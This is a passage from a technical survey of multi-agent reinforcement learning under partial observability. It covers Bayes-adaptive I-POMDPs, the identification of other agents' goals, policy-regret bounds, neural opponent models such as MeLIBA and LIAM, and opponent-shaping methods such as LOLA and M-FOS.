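After a growl, the first player is certain, so ten samples from its belief are all "left" or all "right". After silence, its belief is 50–50, and ten samples are all the same only about 0.2% of the time. But a single sample is "left" half the time in both cases, so the second player can't use it to tell the two cases apart. In the experiments, agents that learned from ten samples solved the game and agents that learned from one failed. The same happened in a version with a third player, which had to model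 the second player's belief about the first.

Moreno and colleagues also used a larger game based on rock-paper-scissors, in which two players move around a 15-by-23 grid and collect items that beat the other's collection. Agents with beliefs about the physical state did better than both agents of similar size without a belief model and agents trained to predict the opponent's actions and observations. Agents with beliefs about the opponent's beliefs did better still when they used ten samples, but not when they used one.

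The amount of computation is $O((nK)^l)$ for $n$ agents and nesting depth $l$, so it still grows exponentially with depth. However, the designer chooses $K$, whereas the number of exact models can grow on every turn. Moreno and colleagues expect strongly diminishing returns from deeper nesting, and they tested only up to beliefs about beliefs about beliefs.

Training also requires information that $i$ wouldn't normally have. After each game, the learner receives all of the other agents' observations and actions, and a hand-made summary of the hidden state, such as how many rocks, papers and scissors each player had collected. Agent $i$ doesn't need this information during play, but it can't train its belief model this way on opponents whose observations stay private.

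## Learning the world model and the other agent together

Every planner discussed so far has started with a complete world model. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn how that environment works while also working out what $j$ intends, and it must do both from a single stream of observations.

### What the belief update has to know

In the interactive belief update, $i$ multiplies its old belief by probabilities that describe the world and $j$, so it needs all of them to compute the result. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi include these probabilities in the definition of an I-POMDP, so their agent has them from the start. The table lists them for the earlier example, which has 10 physical states, with 4 actions and 5 observations for each agent.

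| Part of the world model | What $i$ uses it for | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions $T(s' \mid s,a_i,a_j)$ | Predicting the next physical state | 1,600 |
| $i$'s observations, $O_i$ | Weighing what it has just observed | 800 |
| $j$'s observations, $O_j$ | Working out what $j$ may have observed | 800 |
| $j$'s rewards, $R_j$ | Predicting $j$'s action, if the model of $j$ is intentional | 160 |

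This makes 3,360 entries, compared with 600 for an agent alone in the same environment. If $j$ may be mistaken about how the world works, $i$ also needs to learn what $j$ believes the transition function and $O_j$ to be, which adds another 2,400 entries. $O_j$ is especially hard to learn because $i$ never sees what $j$ observes.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids this task. A model-free algorithm learns from rewards how good each action is, without estimating any transition or observation probabilities. In the tiger game, it could learn that opening the right-hand door is a good action after two growls from the left, without estimating that its hearing is 85% accurate or even representing $j$. This works while the game and $j$ stay the same, but it supplies none of the tables above. If a different agent replaces $j$, the learner has no separate estimate of $j$ to revise.

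A neural network with memory doesn't automatically learn to infer the hidden state. Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, point out that a representation learned only from rewards doesn't predict features of the hidden state or how the environment changes, and has no explicit measure of the agent's uncertainty. They instead train a separate network to infer the state from the agent's history, using data labelled with the true states, which must therefore be available for a period before the main training.

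### Unknown probabilities as hidden state

Bayesian reinforcement learning treats an unknown probability as part of the hidden state. What the agent knows about that probability is usually represented by a set of counts. Suppose $i$ wants to learn how often a driver gives way, and starts with a count of 1 for each possibility. If the driver then gives way in 6 of 8 encounters, the counts become 7 and 3, and $i$'s estimate is 0.7. The counts also record how firm the estimate is. Counts of 700 and 300 would also give 0.7, but one more encounter would hardly change that estimate. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown probabilities.

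When $i$ sees the physical state and $j$'s actions, learning $j$'s policy in this way takes very little computation. *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (2013) notes that, with a Dirichlet prior, the belief update just adds 1 to a count.

Hidden states make this much harder, because the agent no longer knows which count to increase. Suppose an agent alone in the tiger game doesn't know how accurate its hearing is. It starts with counts of 3 for growls from the tiger's side and 1 for growls from the other side, so its estimated accuracy is 0.75. It then hears a growl from the left. The counts should become 4 and 1 if the tiger is on the left, or 3 and 2 if it is on the right. The agent has to keep both possibilities, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

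A second growl from the left has probability $4/5$ under the first set of counts and $2/5$ under the second, so the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left rises to $0.6/0.7$, or about 0.86. An agent that knew its accuracy was exactly 0.75 would have reached 0.9. The learner is less certain because, if the first growl was wrong, the second is more likely to be wrong too.

This model is the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) credits to Ross and colleagues. It turns learning into planning. An optimal policy for the enlarged POMDP explores exactly as much as is worthwhile given the prior, because better counts lead to better decisions later. But the counts can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many hidden states. Even over a limited number of turns, the number is very large.

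### Adding counts to an I-POMDP

*Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* (Ng, Boakye and colleagues, 2012) combined this idea with models of $j$. In a BA-IPOMDP, the hidden state contains the physical state, a model of $j$, and three sets of counts: one for transitions, one for $i$'s observations and one for $j$'s. Agent $i$ doesn't see $j$'s observations, so it keeps a belief about those counts too. The model of $j$ can also contain counts, so $i$ can represent $j$ as still learning. The nesting ends at level 0 with an ordinary Bayes-adaptive POMDP.

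Ng and colleagues estimate how many hidden states this creates, before adding the models of $j$. If each agent has received $n$ observations, each of one of $|\Omega|$ kinds, there are up to

$$|S|^2\binom{n+|\Omega|-1}{|\Omega|-1}^2$$

states. A single-agent Bayes-adaptive POMDP has the same expression without the squares. In the two-player tiger game, with two physical states and six possible observations, this gives:

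| Observations received | Bayes-adaptive POMDP | BA-IPOMDP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,006 | 36,072,036 |
| 100 | About 193 million | About $3.7 \times 10^{16}$ |

The formula leaves out the transition counts, which would increase these numbers further.

Ng and colleagues extended the interactive particle filter by adding a complete set of counts to each particle. The program copies each particle once for every combination of a new physical state and an observation by $j$, instead of drawing one new physical state. It adds 1 to the matching counts in each copy. The copy's weight is the product of the probabilities of the transition, $i$'s observation and $j$'s observation, all estimated from the counts before this update.

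The experiments used the two-player tiger game, with one level of nesting and two-step plans. In most of them, an agent had to learn only the 12 probabilities for what it hears when both agents listen. The table shows results for one learning agent whose opponent already knew the correct probabilities. The "error" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated probabilities after 100 episodes. It is 0 when they match.

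| Particles | Average reward per episode | Final error | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −15.9 | 1.21 | 0.22 s |
| 8 | −6.3 | 0.52 | 1.09 s |
| 16 | −1.8 | 0.26 | 4.53 s |

More particles clearly helped, but each doubling made the program four or five times slower. The remaining experiments used 16 particles, a very small sample of the possible counts.

Agents earned less when both were learning than when only one was, but they still did better than agents that kept the wrong probabilities. More surprisingly, an agent's rewards fell substantially when it modelled its opponent as a learner but the opponent knew the game. Ng and colleagues think this happened because the agent expected its opponent to listen a lot to learn, and so listened more itself.

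They also tried to learn 32 transition probabilities at the same time, in a version where the tiger returns to the left door 75% of the time. The agents earned good rewards but didn't learn the transitions well, because the game revealed the tiger's position only after someone opened a door.

### One set of counts for the world and the other agent

If $i$ only wants a good response to the $j$ it has met, it may not need separate counts for the world and for $j$. Oliehoek and Amato (2014), in *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty*, pair the physical state with $j$'s internal state, such as the current node of its controller. Writing $\bar s$ for this pair, they count how often $\bar s$ and $i$'s action lead to a new pair $\bar s'$ and an observation $o_i$. The estimated probability is

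$$\Pr(\bar s', o_i \mid \bar s, a_i) = \frac{\chi(\bar s,a_i,\bar s',o_i)}{\sum_{\bar s'',\,o}\chi(\bar s,a_i,\bar s'',o)}$$

where $\chi$ is the count. This one number combines the effects of the transition function, both agents' sensors and $j$'s policy, so $i$ never has to consider the infinitely many policies that $j$ might have. If $i$'s rewards depend on $j$'s action, the internal state also has to record that action.

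However, the combined table has many more numbers to learn from the same experience. If $j$ has five internal states in the example with 10 physical states, the combined table has $50 \times 4 \times 50 \times 5 = 50{,}000$ counts. Separate tables for transitions, both agents' observations, $j$'s choice of action and $j$'s changes of internal state would have 3,720 entries. If another agent replaces $j$, $i$ also can't reuse what it learned about the world, because each count mixes the world's behaviour with $j$'s.

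Oliehoek and Amato prove that the ratios of the true counts converge to the true probabilities. But agent $i$ never observes those counts, and its belief about them may not converge.

They also bound the effect of a mistake about $j$'s policy. Suppose every action probability in $i$'s model of $j$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Over an unlimited horizon, the expected total reward of any policy for $i$ then changes by at most

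$$\frac{\epsilon\,|A_j|\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With three actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, this is $1{,}140\,\epsilon R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, the bound is informative when $\epsilon$ is below about 1.8%. That is still demanding, but far less so than the 0.04% in Hoang and Low's bound.

Oliehoek and Amato use Monte Carlo tree search to choose actions. Their planner draws one complete set of probabilities at the start of each simulation and uses it until the simulation ends, because calculating new probabilities from the counts at every simulated step would be slow. They prove that the estimated values still converge to near-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows.

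The tests again used small games. In a three-turn tiger game where $i$ knew $j$'s policy but not the world's probabilities, $i$ came close to the optimal expected reward of 5.19 within 250 episodes. It also came close to the optimum of −0.28 when it didn't know $j$'s policy, but in that test $j$ listened on every turn. In the other game, two agents try to meet on a two-by-two grid, and $j$ follows a three-node controller. After 250 episodes, $i$ was still well below the five-turn optimum of 1.94, even when it knew $j$'s policy.

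*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) applies the same model to teams of a human and an AI.

### When different explanations fit the same data

Even with more data, $i$ can't always tell which part of its experience is due to the world and which part is due to $j$. Suppose a gate on $i$'s route closes on 30% of turns, and $i$ can't see why. Perhaps $j$ presses a button on 30% of turns and the button always works, or perhaps $j$ presses it on 60% of turns and it works half the time. Both explanations give every sequence of openings and closings the same probability, so under Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at $i$'s prior odds, however long $i$ watches.

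This is an identification problem, and it doesn't affect $i$'s predictions while everything stays the same. It matters if $i$ must decide whether to repair the button, or if a new agent arrives and presses it every turn. With that new agent, the gate would close every time under one explanation and half the time under the other. Oliehoek and Amato's combined counts give only the 30% figure, so they don't determine which explanation is right.

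An agent's own sensors can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent in the tiger game initially considers every hearing accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it hears eight out of ten growls from the left, the tiger may be on the left and the agent's hearing mostly accurate, or the tiger may be on the right and the agent's hearing mostly wrong. Both fit equally well, so listening can never raise the agent's belief in either location above 0.5. It has to open a door to find out. Oliehoek and Amato avoided this by starting with counts that slightly favoured correct hearing.

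$j$'s goals are harder still to identify. A $j$ that listens on every turn of the tiger game may enjoy listening as much as finding the prize, or it may want the prize but be unable to hear where the growls come from. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, but if its hearing improved, it would start opening doors only if it wanted the prize. The purpose of inferring goals was to predict $j$ in new situations like this, where a wrong explanation does the most damage.

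Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018), in *Learning Others’ Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, tried to infer almost a complete intentional model. They point out that the BA-IPOMDP doesn't learn rewards, so they added rewards to what is inferred. In a two-player tiger game, $i$ had to estimate eight numbers about $j$: its initial belief, two transition probabilities, two hearing accuracies and three rewards. The program used 2,000 particles, which is a small sample, since a grid with only three values per number would have 6,561 points.

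After 50 turns with a $j$ that waited for three growls in a row from one side, the average estimates were close to the true values. For example, the estimated hearing accuracy was 0.82 (true value 0.85), and the three estimated rewards were −0.95, −99.23 and 10.09 (true values −1, −100 and 10).

The reward estimates are closer to the true values than $j$'s behaviour alone can explain. Multiplying all of $j$'s rewards by 1.5 gives −1.5, −150 and 15, and doesn't change $j$'s best action in any situation, so $i$ can't tell −100 from −150 by watching $j$. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's prior didn't favour either value, because it was flat from −200 to 200 for each reward.

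Han and Gmytrasiewicz also tested a $j$ that alternated between listening and opening a door, and one that always listened. They note that the estimates become less definite as $j$'s policy gets simpler, because more models produce the same policy. For all three versions of $j$, $i$ made fewer wrong predictions than if it had counted $j$'s past actions or assumed that $j$ acted at random. Good predictions of $j$ in familiar situations therefore don't show that $i$ has found $j$'s real goals.

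### What an agent can learn when the other agent responds

Agent $j$ may also change its behaviour in response to $i$'s policy, so data collected under one policy may not show what would happen under another. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves, under several conditions, how quickly $i$ can learn in this case.

Regret is the reward an agent misses by not having played the best fixed policy from the start. The ordinary definition assumes that $j$ would have acted the same way whatever $i$ did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose $j$ copies $i$'s last move and $i$ always defects. After the first round, both get 1 per round. Since $j$ kept defecting, cooperating would have earned 0 against those moves, so the ordinary regret is zero. But if $i$ had always cooperated, $j$ would have cooperated too and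 $i$ would have earned 3 per round.

Policy regret counts this missed reward. Over $T$ episodes, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[V(\pi, R(\pi)) - V(\pi_t, g_t)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_t$ and $g_t$ are the policies that $i$ and $j$ actually used in episode $t$, and $R(\pi)$ is the policy $j$ would settle into if $i$ always used $\pi$. $V$ is $i$'s expected reward in one episode.

Arora's proof splits each step in two. One part uses only the world's probabilities to work out what would follow from each possible action of $j$. The other part weights these outcomes by the probability that $j$ takes each action. Agent $i$ can then estimate the world and $j$'s way of responding separately, if the following conditions hold:

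- $j$'s policy depends on at most the last $m$ policies that $i$ used, through a rule that never changes. If $j$'s memory has no limit, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per episode shrinks to zero. An extension covers opponents whose memory fades at a steady rate.
- Small changes in $i$'s policy, as they appear to $j$, cause only small changes in $j$'s response.
- Any difference between two possible worlds shows up in $i$'s next $\kappa$ observations with at least a certain strength.
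- The true world and the true response rule are among the models that $i$ considers, and every model gives every possible sequence of events some minimum probability.

The condition on observations is similar to the observability condition for planning, but it applies to several observations together, which suits intentions better. A technical version of the condition also requires that no false world can imitate the true one when combined with a different response rule. The gate example violates this requirement if both explanations are on $i$'s list. The theorem therefore assumes that $i$'s data can separate the world's effects from $j$'s behaviour, and shows how fast $i$ can learn under that assumption.

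The algorithm keeps every model that fits the past data almost as well as the best one. From these, it chooses the model and policy that together give the highest expected reward. It plays that policy for $m-1$ episodes without recording anything, so that $j$'s response can settle. It then continues with the same policy and collects data, doubling the maximum number of episodes each time it chooses a new policy. If the data contradict the chosen model, it stops early and chooses again. Without this early stop, an agent could follow a bad policy for a constant fraction of all the episodes.

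For a fixed problem, the policy regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes. No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. Arora's proof uses a game in which $i$ sees everything and $j$ always does the same thing, so $i$ only has to find the best of several options with noisy rewards.

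The size of the problem has a much larger effect. Apart from a smaller term for $j$'s response rule, the measure of how much there is to learn grows like

$$H\,|S|^2\,|A_i|\,|A_j|\,\bigl(|\Omega_i|\,|\Omega_j|\bigr)^{\kappa}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. In the example with 10 physical states, 4 actions and 5 observations, with $H = 10$ and $\kappa = 2$, this is 10 million. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the terms for $j$'s response rule and memory, the guarantee becomes better than the worst possible regret only after about 1.7 trillion episodes. An actual learner might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

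The guarantee also covers only the number of episodes. Choosing the best combination of a policy and a model is at least as hard as planning in a known POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete. Arora warns readers to treat the statistical result separately from computing time. Sampling a model according to its probability might be easier than searching for the most favourable one, but nobody has proved a similar guarantee for that method against opponents that respond.

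### Training a network to summarise the history

In practice, researchers often replace both the world model and the belief update with a neural network. The network takes $i$'s history as input and produces a short list of numbers, which a reinforcement learner uses as extra input. A second training task, usually predicting something about $j$, helps train the network to retain relevant information.

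Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues developed one such method, MeLIBA, in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021). LIAM, from *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021), uses less information. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) presents a third method. The methods differ in what $i$ sees during play and in what the network learns to predict.

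| Method | Input during play | Training target | Opponents or partners in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | All states, both agents' actions and $i$'s rewards | $j$'s future actions | Random draws from a chosen set |
| LIAM | $i$'s own observations and actions | $j$'s current observation and action | Ten fixed policies |
| Petran and Edelkamp | $i$'s own recent observations | The place $j$ is heading for | One fixed rule, after practice on games between two |

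#### MeLIBA

MeLIBA's network describes $j$ with two sets of numbers, one for lasting traits and one for a condition that can change during a game. It gives an average and a measure of uncertainty for each number. The policy receives the averages and the uncertainties, so it can learn to gather information when the uncertainty is high.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA on 13 rounds of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. Agent $j$ swerves only after $i$ has swerved a fixed number of times in a row (one, two or three), and $i$ doesn't know the number. The best policy is to keep swerving until $j$ swerves, which reveals the number, and then to use it to exploit $j$. MeLIBA learned this policy, and one of its latent variables came to track how often the agents had swerved. But an ordinary network with memory, trained only on rewards,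 also learned the best policy.

The prediction task helped in a larger game, in which two agents collect coloured coins on a 10-by-10 grid and take them to matching banks. The partner collects one colour or alternates between two, so $i$ should concentrate on the others. MeLIBA scored 10.1, compared with 7.7 for the network trained only on rewards and 1.3 for a policy that couldn't adapt to its partner. A simple classifier could accurately identify the partner's type from MeLIBA's numbers, but was less accurate when using the memory of the network trained only on rewards.

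MeLIBA learns to approximate a Bayesian belief, but nothing guarantees that its averages and uncertainties match those of the exact belief. Which play counts as good also depends on the set of opponents sampled in training. Exact Bayesian inference depends on its prior too, but it at least lets $i$ check how improbable the observed behaviour is under every model on the list. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that $j$ forgets everything between games and leave to future work opponents that learn from one game to the next.

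#### LIAM

In LIAM, $i$ doesn't see the full state or $j$'s actions. During training, one network summarises $i$'s history, and a second learns to reconstruct $j$'s observation and action from that summary. During play, $i$ uses only the first network, so it needs no private information from $j$.

One of the test games shows how much an agent can infer from another's reactions. Two agents, $i$ and $j$, each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, but neither knows in advance what the other's messages mean. In one episode, $i$ was red, but by the seventh step its network predicted that $i$ was blue, and $i$ was heading for the blue landmark. It sent several more messages, watched how $j$ moved, and turned towards the red landmark after the tenth step. On average, after ten steps, the network could identify both $i$'s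 colour and $j$'s next action more than 90% of the time.

Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a version that could see $j$'s observations and actions during play, and with a network that had memory but no model of $j$. In all three test games, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of the better-informed version than to those of the network without a model. A variant of LIAM trained to reconstruct $i$'s own data instead of $j$'s did worse than every other variant they tried. Training on $j$'s private data therefore seems to be important.

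Training LIAM took between 10 and 40 million time steps, whereas the Bayesian learners of Oliehoek and Amato had at most 1,250. The comparison isn't direct, because LIAM's games are much larger and it learns about ten policies at once. LIAM needs a great deal of experience in advance, but then adapts to a familiar $j$ within a few steps.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM against the same ten policies it had trained with, so the results don't show how it would perform with an unfamiliar policy. They also point out that $j$'s actions have to affect what $i$ observes. Otherwise the network can learn only an average over the policies in the training set.

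#### When modelling the opponent pays off

Petran and Edelkamp asked when such a network is worth having. In their game, two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only nearby cells. The network takes up to 50 past observations and produces a heatmap, which gives the probability that each cell is $j$'s destination. The reinforcement learner receives the heatmap as an extra layer of its map.

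$j$'s intended destination is never given, so the training program infers it afterwards. When $j$ reaches a piece of food, the program labels every step since $j$'s previous meal with that location. It labels any steps after the last meal with $j$'s final position. This labelling needs the true state of the game, but only during training. The network must also first be trained on recorded games. Otherwise, the early heatmaps are close to random, and the learner starts to ignore them and rarely recovers.

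The agents trained against a greedy opponent that heads for the nearest food. The table shows results for a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food, from training runs in which the ordinary learner also worked reasonably well. The advantage is how much more food per game the agent with the heatmap collected. The last column shows results after Petran and Edelkamp replaced the trained agent's heatmap with zeros.

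| Opponent | Vision (cells) | Advantage | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Picks food at random | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Picks food at random | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracks the learner | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracks the learner | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Against the greedy opponent, the learner relied on the heatmap more when it could see less. The heatmap gave little advantage against the tracker, which always knows where the learner is and tries to reach the learner's nearest food first. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's goal depends on the learner, so predicting that goal adds little to what the learner already knows. On a second map with food close together, the advantage also nearly disappeared when the ordinary learner trained well, because losing one piece of food made little difference.

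The heatmap also improved training in runs where the ordinary learner was unstable. With a vision of five cells and a less reliable training method, all three runs of the ordinary learner ended at less than half of the 3.5 pieces of food that equally skilled players would each get. The agent with the heatmap collected 1.50 more pieces than the ordinary learner, and still collected 0.84 more when Petran and Edelkamp blanked the heatmap. Much of the gain therefore came from better training rather than from predicting $j$ during play.

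A simpler input could replace part of the model. Petran and Edelkamp also gave both learners a map of estimated food and opponent positions. With this map, the heatmap agent's average advantage over the ordinary learner in games against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 pieces with a vision of five cells. With a vision of two cells, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60, so predicting $j$'s destination was still useful when the agent could see very little.

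These results come from three training runs per setting, and some differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The opponent that picks food at random was new to the reinforcement learner, but it had appeared in the recorded games used to train the heatmap. Blanking the heatmap also gives the agent an input it has never seen, which may explain part of the drop. The heatmap summarises past observations that the ordinary learner doesn't receive, so the experiments can't fully separate the value of modelling $j$ from the value of memory.

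## Other agents that learn

Most of the opponents in the last section followed a fixed rule. If $j$ is also learning, its policy changes during play, partly in response to what $i$ does. These changes make the environment non-stationary for an independent learner. A learning-aware agent accounts for how its own behaviour changes what $j$ learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, $i$ might copy $j$'s last move for a while, so that $j$ learns that cooperating brings more reward.

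### A learner as part of the hidden state

Let $\phi_j$ be the parameters of $j$'s current policy, and let $D_j$ be the experience it has stored for further training. If $j$ sees the physical state and both actions, the enlarged state $x = (s, \phi_j, D_j)$ changes with probability

$$P(x' \mid x, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_{\phi_j}(a_j \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, U(\phi_j', D_j' \mid \phi_j, D_j, s, a_i, a_j, s')$$

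where $U$ is $j$'s update rule. The parameters change, but the functions on the right-hand side don't, so the enlarged process is stationary. If $i$ doesn't know the update rule, the state also has to record which rule $j$ uses. The I-POMDP's assumption that $i$ can't directly change $j$'s model still holds, because $i$ affects $\phi_j$ only through what $j$ observes.

This approach can require many hidden states. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy that remembers one round has five parameters: the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If each parameter can take 11 values (0, 0.1, ..., 1), there are $11^5 = 161{,}051$ candidate policies, and $i$'s belief assigns a probability to each. A computer can easily update that many numbers, but a planner then has to work in a belief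 space with 161,050 dimensions.

This grid is also too coarse for a learner. If each update changes a probability by 0.01, rounding to the nearest 0.1 undoes the change, so the modelled $j$ never learns. A grid with steps of 0.01 has $101^5$, or about 10.5 billion, candidates.

A neural network with 10,000 parameters is small by current standards, but even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be $2^{10{,}000}$ possible networks, a number with 3,011 digits. Adam, a common training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every parameter that affect the next update. The stored experience adds more possibilities, since 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can have about $10^{602}$ different records. Agent $i$ knows the record if $j$ has only played against $i$, but not if $j$ has also learned from other agents.

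Merging models that behave alike is less useful when agent $j$ learns. Suppose $j$ always takes the action with the higher estimated reward. One version of $j$ estimates 5.0 for cooperating and 4.9 for defecting, and another estimates 5.0 and 1.0. Both cooperate now, but one bad round may make the first version switch. Agent $i$ can safely merge two learners only if they would also behave alike after every future update.

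### Steering a learner that hides nothing

If agent $i$ knows $j$'s payoffs, update rule and starting parameters, and the rule involves no randomness, then $i$ can calculate $j$'s parameters at every point. Choosing a good sequence of actions is still hard, even though nothing is hidden.

The known results concern repeated games in which $j$ is a no-regret learner, meaning that its regret per round shrinks to zero. One such learner is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. It adds up what each of its actions would have earned so far and gives more probability to actions with higher totals. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds can always come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions against Hedge.

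*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to a wide class of learners that give little probability to any action whose total payoff falls far behind another's. The problem stays hard even if $i$ may randomise in every round and the target is only the payoff of the best deterministic sequence of actions.

The proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network of $N$ points such that no two in the set are connected. For each point, agent $i$ has one action that activates it and another that harvests it. Agent $i$ earns 1 only when it harvests a point while agent $j$ plays that point's matching action. Agent $j$ also has an alarm action for each connection.

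Suppose a setup phase leaves the total for every matching action at −100 and for every alarm at −150. Activating a point for 150 rounds raises the total for its matching action to 50 and the totals for the alarms on its connections to 0. Then $j$ plays the matching action, and $i$ can harvest the point for about 50 rounds, each of which lowers that action's total by 1. If $i$ later activates a connected point, the total for that point's matching action also rises to 50, but the total for the alarm on their connection reaches 150, so $j$ plays the alarm and $i$ earns nothing.

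Agent $i$ can therefore earn about 50 for each point in a set with no connections between its points. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that any sufficiently profitable sequence, however it mixes the actions, yields a large set of this kind. Even finding a set within a certain constant factor of the largest is NP-hard, so finding a nearly optimal sequence is NP-hard too.

Zero-sum games are much easier. In each round, $i$ can play a best response to $j$'s current probabilities, which earns at least the value of the game, the average reward that $i$ can guarantee against any opponent. Because $j$'s regret limits how much more any sequence could earn, this strategy falls short of the best sequence by at most that regret, which becomes negligible per round. Assos and colleagues list other cases with efficient algorithms, including games with two actions per player, learners with a small memory,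 and certain auctions and contracts.

If $i$ doesn't know how $j$ learns, a good strategy may not exist. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers an $i$ that knows only that $j$ is a no-regret learner with one of two possible sets of payoffs. $i$ aims for the reward it would get by committing to its best fixed strategy and letting $j$ respond optimally. Whatever method $i$ uses, there is some no-regret learner against which $i$ falls short of that reward by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) instead assumes that $j$'s way of learning belongs to a known set, and looks for a strategy that adapts to the history of play and does well across the whole set, as a planner might with a short list of policies.

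### Looking one update ahead

A learning-aware agent can avoid keeping a belief over all possible learners by making a single prediction of $j$'s next update. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind, known as LOLA. It assumes that $j$ is a naive learner, which treats $i$'s policy as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that most improves its own expected reward $V_j$:

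$$\Delta\phi_j = \eta\,\nabla_{\phi_j} V_j(\phi_i,\phi_j)$$

LOLA then tries to improve $V_i(\phi_i, \phi_j + \Delta\phi_j)$, the reward that $i$ expects after this update. It changes $i$'s parameters by

$$\delta\,\nabla_{\phi_i} V_i + \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\phi_j}V_i\bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\phi_i}\nabla_{\phi_j}V_j$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first term is $i$'s own naive update. In the second term, $\nabla_{\phi_j}V_i$ measures how a change in $j$'s policy would affect $i$'s reward. The matrix of second derivatives measures how a change in $i$'s policy would affect $j$'s update.

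In matching pennies, where $i$ wants the coins to match, suppose each player's only parameter is its probability of showing heads, which is 0.8 for $i$ and 0.5 for $j$. $i$'s naive update is zero, because all its policies are equally good when $j$ shows heads half the time. But $j$ can gain by showing tails more often, and its next update will move it that way. With rewards of +1 and −1, the second term is $1.2 \times (-4)\,\delta\eta = -4.8\,\delta\eta$, so LOLA lowers $i$'s probability of heads towards 0.5.

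LOLA needs $j$'s payoffs and parameters as well as its learning rule. If $j$'s parameters are private, $i$ can fit a model to $j$'s past actions and use the fitted parameters instead. These won't match the real ones exactly, because a neural network can produce the same behaviour with many different parameters.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The table shows results from 50 training runs with exact derivatives, in which each agent's policy depended only on the previous round.

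| Measure | Two naive learners | Two LOLA learners |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: plays tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 81.0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: reward per round | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Matching pennies: reaches the Nash equilibrium | 0% | 98.8% |

When the agents estimated the derivatives from sampled games, LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time and earned −1.17 per round.

The Coin Game is a larger test in which two agents, each with its own colour, collect coins on a three-by-three grid. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters.

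When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA, but it didn't help. Against a LOLA opponent, it earned −1.17 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, while an ordinary LOLA agent earned −1.04.

### Treating a whole learning run as a game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) looked further ahead in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their method, M-FOS, treats $j$'s whole learning run as a larger game in which each step is a complete episode of the original game. $i$'s action is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its total reward from that episode. $j$ updates its own policy between episodes.

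In general, this larger game is a POMDP whose hidden state contains both agents' policy parameters. M-FOS learns by trial and error how $j$ learns. Over many complete learning runs, it gradually finds which sequences of policies bring the most reward, without calculating a belief about the parameters or using a formula for $j$'s updates.

In the prisoner's dilemma tests, however, M-FOS could see the policy that $j$ had used in the previous episode. All the opponents based their updates only on the current policies, so nothing relevant was hidden and the POMDP became an MDP. These tests show that M-FOS can learn to steer an opponent whose parameters it can see, but they did not test whether it can infer those parameters.

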